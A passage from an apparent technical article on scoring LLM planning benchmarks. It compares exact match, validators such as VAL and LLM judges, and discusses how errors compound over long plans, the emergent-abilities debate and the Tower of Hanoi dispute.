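| The same, and flight direction ignored | 1 | 4 | 2 |
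| Only the number of cities and days checked | 6 | 24 | 720 |

All three trips therefore have only one correct plan under the strict reading, but two of them have more than one under a looser reading that many people would find natural. The designers seem to have intended the strict reading, since the event dates exactly match the reference stay in both trips that Zheng and colleagues print with a solution. The prompts don't state this, however, so both papers could be describing the tasks accurately under different readings.

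To test their checker, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write one plan for each of 100 trips, and two of the researchers compared the checker's verdicts with their own assessment. The checker was exactly right in 95 cases, and the other five involved minor discrepancies such as a misinterpreted constraint. This is accurate enough for measuring average constraint satisfaction, which was their purpose, but it's weaker support for the claim about valid trips. With five errors in 100, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the sample covered trips in general, not the plans that met every constraint and failed exact match. Checking those plans by hand would show whether they are valid.

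Some of the mismatches may also come from wording alone, because the researchers interpreted exact match as including phrasing. According to Drchal's description, the official metric does not compare phrasing.

Gemini-3-flash's score of 98.4% is indirect evidence that most trips have only one valid plan. Suppose a share s of the trips had two valid plans, and an agent that never made a mistake chose between them at random. Its expected accuracy would be 1 − s/2, so a score of 98.4% would imply that only about 3% of trips had a second plan. This estimate is rough because the samples were small, the judge may have been lenient, and NATURAL PLAN has been public since 2024, so the model could have seen the answers in training. Even so, a model could hardly match the reference this often if the prompts regularly allowed more than one plan. Most trips probably have one answer for an agent that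 reads event dates strictly and counts each travel day toward both cities, and some probably have several for an agent that doesn't.

### How designers can secure a single answer

A benchmark designer can search for every valid answer before publishing a task. Lee and colleagues left calendar tasks out of their experiments because a program can solve them by trying every slot, but this also lets a designer count the valid answers. A working week of five eight-hour days has only 80 half-hour slots that start on the hour or half hour. For trips, the stay lengths fix the dates once the order of cities is known, so a program only has to try the orders. Ten cities have 3,628,800 orders, which is still manageable. For larger tasks, the designer can give the constraints to a solver, a program that finds values to satisfy them, and then run it again with an added constraint that forbids the first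 solution. If the solver proves that no other solution exists, the first one is unique.

A search only covers the constraints that someone has written in a formal language. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) wrote these constraints by hand for NATURAL PLAN and counted any plan that met them as correct. Their constraints for trips include the permitted direction of travel and the city where the traveller must be on a given day, which determine whether a trip has only one answer. The work was so laborious that they covered only 100 tasks of each type.

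Leaving the translation to a language model takes less work but is risky. Amonkar and colleagues had models turn tasks into programs, then examined a sample of the failures. Most of the semantic errors came from constraints the model had defined wrongly, and for Qwen3 the share was 95%. A search based on wrong constraints could prove that an answer is unique for a task that differs from the one in the benchmark.

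Another approach is to let several plans satisfy the constraints and then tell the agent how to choose between them. Masud, Alam and Islam (2026), in *BANGLAPLAN*, built a benchmark of 1,000 planning problems in Bangla this way. Of these, 744 have a solution, and the agent should answer that the other 256 are impossible. Each prompt gives the constraints and, where needed, a ranked list of objectives and a tie-breaking rule. The reference answer follows in steps:

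- S₀ is the set of all plans that meet the constraints.
- Sₖ is the set of plans in Sₖ₋₁ that do best on objective k.
- After the last objective, the tie-breaking rule selects one of the remaining plans.

A scheduling problem might ask for the earliest finish, then the earliest start of the first task, and then settle remaining ties by the order of task numbers. For Harold and Patrick, S₀ would contain the six slots, and the single objective "as early as possible" would leave only 9:30. Masud and colleagues also clarify conventions that could confuse an agent, such as whether the first date is day 0 and whether days are counted as 24-hour periods. A similar clarification in NATURAL PLAN's trip problems would have settled how to count travel days.

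Masud and colleagues then looked at plans that exact match had marked wrong, to see whether they were really bad. They compared a weak model with a strong one:

| Reason for the mismatch | Qwen3.5-2B (50 of 522 wrong plans) | GPT-6.1 Sol (all 6 wrong plans) |
|---|---|---|
| The plan breaks a constraint | 49 | 2 |
| The plan is valid but not the best | 0 | 1 |
| The plan is as good as the reference but fails a tie-break | 1 | 3 |

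Almost all of Qwen3.5-2B's failures were real. For example, it scheduled visits before an office opened and chose a route that cost 3,700 taka on a budget of 2,100. Half of GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong plans only broke a tie the wrong way. One booked a supply slot at 11:20 although the line was free from 10:00. Another of its plans was valid but cost 6,960 taka, 35 more than the best plan.

Strict scoring against a well-specified reference therefore loses very little accuracy when the agent is weak. A larger share of a strong agent's remaining errors may be harmless, although six plans are too few to establish a pattern. The effect on the total score is small in any case, since accepting the three tied plans would have raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 98.7% to 99.0%. Those three plans also broke a rule stated in the prompt, which is a fairer reason for a 0 than failing to guess an unstated preference.

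Tie-breaking rules remove the open-endedness of real requests, as Masud and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who needs a meeting with a colleague rarely cares which of two equally convenient slots they get, so part of the score measures whether the agent follows instructions that exist only to make scoring easier.

The third safeguard is to have people solve the tasks. For *BANGLAPLAN*, a second person solved each problem from the prompt alone and resolved any disagreement with its author. Claude Opus 5.5 then solved every problem, also without seeing the reference answer, and people reviewed each mismatch. Hiding the reference matters because someone who has seen it is likely to read the prompt in the way that makes it correct. A solver who had never seen NATURAL PLAN's solutions might well have asked how to count a travel day.

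Agreement between solvers still doesn't prove that an answer is unique. Two people who look for the first gap in Patrick's diary would agree on 9:30 and might never notice the other five slots. A search would list those slots immediately, but it wouldn't reveal that readers disagree about whether a traveller has to stay for the whole show.

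## Can a checker accept any valid plan instead?

For many tasks it can. A validator is a program that tests a plan against the task's rules instead of comparing it with a stored answer. The score is still 1 or 0, but every plan that works gets a 1, including plans the benchmark's designers never thought of.

The best-known validator is VAL, which reads tasks written in PDDL. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) reports that most planning competitions use VAL. PlanBench uses the same kind of check.

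### Running a plan through a validator

VAL needs a file that defines the actions, a file with the starting state and goal, and the agent's plan. An LLM usually writes its plan in ordinary English, so a parser has to translate it first. The PlanBench prompts by Valmeekam and colleagues include a solved example with one action per line and a tag to mark the end of the plan. The parser turns "unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block" into (unstack yellow orange). If it can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong, so a validator doesn't remove the formatting problems of exact match. A more tolerant parser helps. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) extends PlanBench's parser to accept, for example, both "t0" and "truck0" for the same truck.

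VAL then simulates the plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) says that VAL checks whether each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and whether the final state satisfies the goal. VAL has to update the state after each action, which is easy because PDDL lists the facts that each action adds and deletes. For example, putting down the yellow block deletes the fact that the hand holds it and adds the facts that the block is on the table, the block is clear and the hand is empty.

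If sᵢ₋₁ is the set of true facts before action aᵢ, then in the simplest form of PDDL:

- aᵢ is possible only if all its preconditions are in sᵢ₋₁.
- The next state is sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − deleted facts) ∪ added facts.
- A plan of n actions is valid if every action is possible and sₙ contains every goal fact.

The check of GPT-4's six-action answer to the four-block problem starts with yellow on orange and red on blue. The problem's goal is to have orange on red.

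| Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack red from blue | Red is on blue and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds red; blue is clear |
| Put down red | The hand holds red | Red is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
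| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

The last state contains the goal, so the plan passes. The validator doesn't check where the yellow block ends up, because the goal doesn't include it. If GPT-4 had left out the second action, the plan would have failed at "unstack red from blue", since the hand would still have been holding the yellow block.

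A validator can also report where a plan goes wrong. In experiments by Armony and colleagues, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule with their first action.

### Current results

GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks in 2023. Newer models do much better, but the recent scores need care. La Malfa and colleagues tested two models on four other parts of PlanBench, both alone and in their system that adds a conventional planner:

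| | Depots | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Obfuscated logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 21.3% | 49.3% | 33.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with a planner | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-flash alone | 99.2% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini-3-flash with a planner | 99.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

(The last two columns replace the usual names of objects and actions with misleading or meaningless ones.)

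Like the NATURAL PLAN scores, these come from GPT-5-mini's variable judgments, not from a validator. Comparing plans with a reference may also favour the system with a planner. PlanBench's reference plans come from the planner Fast Downward, which La Malfa and colleagues also used, so their system was more likely to reproduce them. GPT-5.4 on its own may have found valid plans that the judge rejected. Gemini-3-flash's near-perfect scores suggest that the judge didn't generally reject plans written by a model, but it could still have rejected valid ones from GPT-5.4. Running VAL on the same plans would show whether it did.

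Gemini-3-flash has hardly any room to improve on these four parts of the benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues, although a Stanford collection of published results still lists the benchmark as unsaturated, meaning that better scores are possible.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) does use VAL, in a harder test with 360 newly generated tasks across eight planning domains. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 actions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner in the test, 205 for GPT-5 and none for GPT-3.5. With all the names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

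Exact match would have been a poor way to score this experiment. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table first, so many of its valid plans were probably longer than necessary. Some tasks might also have lacked a reference plan. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, the best planner solved 31 of 45 tasks within its 30-minute limit, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44. A benchmark that took its references from that planner would have had none for at least 13 of the tasks Gemini solved. A validator can score a plan even if nobody has solved the task before.

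Researchers also use VAL when they do have stored plans. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) took its Blocksworld training plans from the Fast-Forward planner, which doesn't guarantee the shortest plan. It used VAL to grade the answers to 2,740 test tasks, so a model didn't lose points for finding a different plan from Fast-Forward's.

### Checking a schedule

NATURAL PLAN's tasks need a different kind of checker, which tests a finished schedule against each constraint. For a calendar task, most of the work is one comparison. A meeting from s to e doesn't clash with an appointment from b to f if

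e ≤ b or s ≥ f.

Harold and Patrick's meeting must also last half an hour and fall between 9:00 and 17:00 on Monday. A meeting from 14:30 to 15:00 passes all these tests. One from 10:15 to 10:45 fails because Patrick has an appointment at 10:30. The checker accepts all six half-hour slots found earlier, while exact match accepts only one.

Meeting tasks need something more like VAL's simulation, such as the step-by-step evaluator that Ge and Guo used.

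A checker doesn't resolve unclear instructions, however. To check a trip, its programmer still has to decide how to count travel days and how much of an event the traveller must attend. An agent that reads the prompt differently from the programmer still gets a 0. The advantage over a stored answer is that these rules are written in the program, where other researchers can find them and object.

### Checking a formal description of the task

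Some agent systems write a PDDL description of the task and leave the planning to a conventional program. Checking whether a planner can solve that description can miss serious mistakes. Suppose a user wants block A on block B, but the model writes the goal as B on A. The description is grammatical, the planner finds a plan, and VAL confirms that the plan meets the stated goal, but no step compares that goal with what the user asked for.

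Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models write PDDL that can be solved but describes the wrong task. Their benchmark, *Planetarium*, pairs 145,918 English task descriptions with correct PDDL versions. Of GPT-4o's outputs, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. A test of solvability alone would therefore have passed almost four times as many outputs as were correct.

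Planetarium compares each output with a single reference, but it compares meaning instead of text. Rosa, Santos and colleagues explain in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that Planetarium represents each description as a graph of objects and the facts that connect them. It also fills in facts that the goal implies. For example, if a world has only blocks A, B and C, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, then C must be on the table. A description that states this is equivalent to one that leaves it out.

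Someone has to program these implications for each domain. Rosa and colleagues could use the equivalence check for Blocksworld and two other domains, but not for depots, logistics or satellites. For those three, they used a simpler test, which checks whether renaming the objects can make the two descriptions list the same facts. That test would reject the description with the harmless omission about block C.

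Equivalence can also be stricter than a user needs. A description that leaves out a block irrelevant to the solution isn't equivalent to the reference, but the resulting plan may still work. The 24.8% figure is therefore probably lower than the share of GPT-4o's descriptions that would lead to a valid plan. Using VAL to check each plan against the correct description would measure that share directly.

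### Asking a language model to judge

Many requests to agents have no formal model. If someone asks for help researching a company and writing up the results, the possible actions depend on a set of software tools, and nobody has listed the tools' preconditions in PDDL. A language model can judge a plan for such a request by reading it.

Early results gave little reason to trust an LLM as the checker. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether Blocksworld plans were valid and, if not, what was wrong with them. It answered correctly in 58.6% of 600 cases, though a validator can do the same check with a few lines of logic.

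Newer judges are better. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,209 planning cases with text, images and video, and uses Gemini 3 Pro to mark the answers. The judge sees a reference plan, but its instructions for complete plans are to check "solvability", not "similarity". To test this approach, the researchers marked 720 plans by hand and compared several judges' verdicts with their own. They also picked out 54 plans that were correct but differed from the reference.

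The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Agreement on all 720 plans | Correct plans rejected (of 413) | Wrong plans accepted (of 307) | Correct but different plans accepted (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 54 | 28 | 52 (96.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 12 | 44 | 50 (92.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 40 | 114 | 51 (94.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.8% | 42 | 96 | Not reported |

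Exact match would have rejected all 54 of the different plans, so the judges are much better on that point. They also don't seem to share a bias against unfamiliar solutions. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 7% of the different plans and 2% of the 213 correct plans that followed the reference, while GPT-5 rejected 4% and 10%.

All 54 plans in this test were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The test shows that these judges accept different valid plans, but we need the larger sample to see whether they can tell good plans from bad ones. In that sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 37% of the wrong plans, compared with 14% for Gemini 3 Pro, even though Claude had done slightly better on the 54 correct plans.

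The judges also depend on the reference more than you would expect from their instructions. Without the reference, Gemini 3 Pro accepted more than twice as many wrong plans. It may use the reference to work out what the task requires, which helps, but an error in the reference could then mislead it.

A lenient judge can also distort comparisons between models, because a weak model produces more wrong plans for it to accept by mistake. When Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, GPT-5 scored 85.0% and InternVL3.5-30B, a small open model, scored 40.0%. Human marking gave 86.7% and 31.7%, so the gap was 45 points with the judge and 55 with human marking. The researchers did all the human marking themselves, so those scores are open to question too.

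### What a validator costs

A validator needs a complete formal model of the task, and writing one takes expertise. To add a domain to PlanBench, researchers have to supply the rules for its actions, a program that generates problems, and a translator between PDDL and English. This work is reasonable for a domain like Blocksworld, where one set of rules covers any number of tasks, but much less so for a hundred unrelated requests that each need their own rules.

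Validators can also contain errors. The release notes on King's College London's page *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* mention "some significant bug fixes" in one version and minor fixes in the next. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, report finding bugs in existing validators. They wrote their own validator and used computer-checked proofs to show that it follows their definition of a valid plan.

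Such a proof is only as good as the definition it relies on, and PDDL is sometimes ambiguous. For example, a designer can declare that an object is "either" a truck or a plane, and that an action accepts either a truck or a ship. The object could qualify because it might be a truck, or not qualify because it might be a plane. Abdulaziz and Lammich chose the second reading. Two validators that use different readings could disagree about whether a plan is valid, even if neither has a bug.

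These problems matter most for complex tasks. Abdulaziz and Koller note that a validator is trustworthy largely because it is simple enough for people to inspect, and that validators become harder to inspect when actions take time and overlap. The rules of Blocksworld fit on half a page, so an error in the validator is much less likely than an error in an agent's plan.

A plain validity check also accepts wasteful plans. VAL would accept a plan that picks up a block and puts it down again fifty times before solving the task. If waste matters, the scorer has to test for it. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), which trains language models on logic and planning problems, accepts any valid plan for ordinary tasks. When cost matters, it also requires the plan to have the optimal cost, as PlanBench does, and uses Fast Downward to find that cost. Unlike exact match, this accepts every optimal plan, but it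 works only when a planner can find the optimum. For larger tasks, a designer could set a limit, such as 20% above the cost of the best known plan.

### When exact match is still the better choice

If a designer has proved that a task has only one valid plan, exact match gives the same scores as a perfect validator, and it is simpler to run and harder to get wrong. The designer may need a formal model to prove uniqueness, but other researchers can use the stored answer without that model.

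Exact match also suits tasks in which the procedure itself is the requirement. If a safety rule requires a technician to switch off the power, test the circuit and then open the cabinet, a plan that skips the test may still get the cabinet open, and a validator would accept it unless its rules included the test. When every step is compulsory, comparing the plan with the official list is the most direct check. When only some steps are compulsory, a checker can combine the two methods. *ProtoReasoning* includes tasks in which the agent must complete a partial plan, and its checker requires the given actions to stay in their exact positions and the whole plan to pass VAL.

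Sometimes the answer goes to another program that accepts only one form of it, such as a fixed sequence of commands for an old machine. Any variation would then cause a real failure, so a score of 0 is fair. But a program can require a fixed format and still accept many different plans. A booking system may require a particular date format, for example, but it will book any available flight, so a format check followed by a validity check would better test an agent that uses it.

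## Why does the score fall so fast as plans get longer?

One wrong step usually makes a plan score 0, whether the scorer uses a stored answer or a validator. Longer plans have more steps that can go wrong, so an agent that rarely makes a mistake at any given step can still fail most long tasks.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose each step of a plan is right with probability p, and getting one step right or wrong has no effect on the others. The chance that two steps are both right is p × p, and the expected accuracy on plans of n steps is

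accuracy = pⁿ.

The probability p is the *step accuracy*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the plan length at which accuracy falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). The last column of this table uses s = 0.5:

| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which accuracy drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
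| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 35 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

A "step" can be an action or any other detail that the scorer compares. An agent that gets each detail right 98% of the time will match about 82% of four-action Blocksworld plans, which have ten details, and 94% of meeting slots, which have three.

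Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as plans get longer even if the agent's ability stays the same. An agent with a step accuracy of 98% scores 82% on 10-step plans and 13% on 100-step plans, although it handles each step equally well in both. Low scores on NATURAL PLAN's ten-city trips, such as o1-preview's 4%, may partly reflect this effect, since each trip has nine flights to get right.

The formula also makes small improvements in step accuracy look large. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% raises the score on 50-step plans from 36% to 61%. If three generations of a model have step accuracies of 90%, 98% and 99.9%, they score 0.5%, 36% and 95% on those plans, so the second generation seems to have suddenly learned to plan.

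### The argument about emergent abilities

Sudden jumps like this caused debate well beyond planning research. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

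Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They start from the observation that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the chance of getting one token right is roughly

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

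where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. An exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is then about p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two measures behave very differently:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

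The number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, while exact-match accuracy rises by 14 points and then by 42.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the improvement with size was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Earlier tests had been too small to show this, because a model with 0.1% accuracy usually gets none of 100 questions right.

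They found the same pattern in published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified in those results appeared under just two scoring rules: exact string match and a rule that gives 1 point if the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option first. They also produced a jump on purpose, using networks that classify images of handwritten digits. The networks improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

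Later work disputes how widely the argument applies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gives the correct option. Performance still rose sharply once the model's training error fell below a certain point. A multiple-choice question has no series of steps whose probabilities multiply, so this result weakens the general claim about scoring but not the pⁿ argument. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

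Other critics object to the replacement measure, token edit distance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that in word-unscrambling tests, it barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact match. It can also hide the size of a mistake, since a sum with one wrong digit gets the same edit distance whether it is off by 1 or by 7,000. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

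Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of sudden emergence were products of the analysis, not that abilities can't emerge suddenly. Their claim matters for planning benchmarks because steady improvement in step accuracy would produce a jump in exact-match accuracy on long plans. Researchers therefore need to measure step accuracy as well before they conclude that an ability emerged suddenly.

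### Are the steps independent?

The formula pⁿ assumes that every step has the same chance of being right and that errors are unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues say openly that this is untrue and use it as an approximation. A version that needs neither assumption is

accuracy = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pₖ is the chance that step k is right *given that all earlier steps were right*. Real agents can do better or worse than pⁿ, depending on how these chances vary.

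Accuracy is higher than pⁿ when errors are concentrated in some of the tasks. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 100% on half the tasks and 96% on the other half, for an average of 98%. On 50-step plans it solves all of the first half and 13% of the second, or about 56% overall, compared with 36% if errors were spread evenly. At 100 steps the difference is larger, 51% against 13%, because the agent still solves all of the easy half.

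Correcting mistakes can also help, but under exact match the agent has to do it before it submits its plan. If the submitted plan contains a mistake and then repairs it, for example by putting down a block that the agent picked up by accident, a validator may still accept the plan, but an exact-match scorer won't.

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, because the researchers supplied the steps and the necessary information. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its trials. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would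 not reach that point until turn 69.

The researchers considered two explanations for the decline. One was that the conversation gets longer, and the other was that a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, which they call self-conditioning. To separate them, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length contributes to the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 that handled a correct history almost perfectly.

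Self-conditioning has little effect on exact match because a plan already scores 0 after its first mistake, and further mistakes can't lower the score. The chances p₁ to pₙ in the formula above are reduced only by the decline that occurs even when all earlier steps are correct. Self-conditioning would have a much larger effect on a score that gives credit for each correct step.

Self-conditioning may also be temporary. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

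In a further test, models received all the words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to the following step accuracies:

| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

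The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long. A benchmark of short questions would show hardly any difference between them.

### Longer tasks for software agents

Adding numbers is far simpler than most work that people give to agents. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured the effect of length on 396 more realistic tasks in code editing, web research and document processing. They ran ten open models for 23,392 trials and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. In most cases a program checked the result. These are the success rates with the simpler of two harnesses:

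| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the independent-error formula predicts. They treat a task of 30–120 minutes as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 22.2%.

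When the same calculation is done for all ten models, eight did *better* than predicted, including Mistral 24B, which scored 62.6% against a prediction of 30%. The factor of four is also a guess, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 tool calls, while a coding task of the same length needs 15–25. Their partial-credit score for coding fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing hardly changed.

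The study attributes the fall to errors that cluster, since an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to stick with it. But at a given average step accuracy, clustering raises the chance of a perfect run, as the example with easy and hard tasks shows. The study's data suggest another cause, that many of the long tasks were harder from the beginning. With GLM-4.5 Air, the share of trials that ended before the agent completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The study is good evidence that success falls with duration, but it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from accumulated errors.

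### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Puzzles make it easier to change the length of a task without changing its rules. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a pile and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

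In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy dropped to about zero. The researchers concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

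They didn't use exact match. Their simulator worked like a validator, so a longer solution than necessary would have passed. But one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, so errors could still multiply. This is how accuracy would fall with a constant step accuracy:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
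| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0 | 2% | 66% |

Doubling the number of moves squares the exact-match accuracy, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model scores 90% at one size, it will score about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as disks are added one at a time. On a chart of score against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

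#### Objections and answers

Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The most damaging concerned a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers to them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that when the boat holds k people and k is at most 3, the puzzle is solvable only for up to 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit for a three-person boat is five pairs.

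Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, an answer of 64,000 tokens can hold the full solution for at most 12 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

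In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion and answered the other objections:

- **Length limits:** The models failed long before they ran out of room. With 10 disks, the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves.
- **Random choice of tokens:** DeepSeek-R1 also failed at temperature 0, and it failed one disk *earlier* than with random sampling.
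- **Writing a program:** Solutions to the puzzle are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a correct program doesn't show that the model can reason through the moves.

The first answer is convincing. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and cutting a list short can't explain an illegal move at its start. Lawsen's own corrected calculation also puts the limit well above the size at which the models failed. The second answer is less convincing, because temperature 0 removes random choices but not mistakes. The most probable token can still be wrong, and such mistakes also accumulate.

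#### Failing to plan or failing to execute

The position of the first error fits the compounding explanation quite well. An agent with 99% step accuracy makes its first error around move 100 on average and, as the table shows, would fail most puzzles with seven or eight disks. But a constant step accuracy can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

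*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the explanation with a variant of the puzzle. Models had to give only the first c moves for 10 disks, and the disks had random labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell sharply as c grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the full algorithm for the puzzle, but this barely improved their results. They took this as a sign of a deeper weakness in following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that the models could already work out what to do but failed to carry it out many times in a row. Both groups accept that long execution was unreliable and differ mainly on whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

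Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that reliability depends heavily on how the agent system handles execution. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, for one move at a time. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same, which suggests that long answers, rather than large puzzles, had made the models less reliable.

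The system then took several answers for each move and chose the first to get k votes more than any other. If the right move competes with a single wrong one, the vote is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. With the same step accuracy but only one answer per move and no vote, it would have had practically no chance of doing so.

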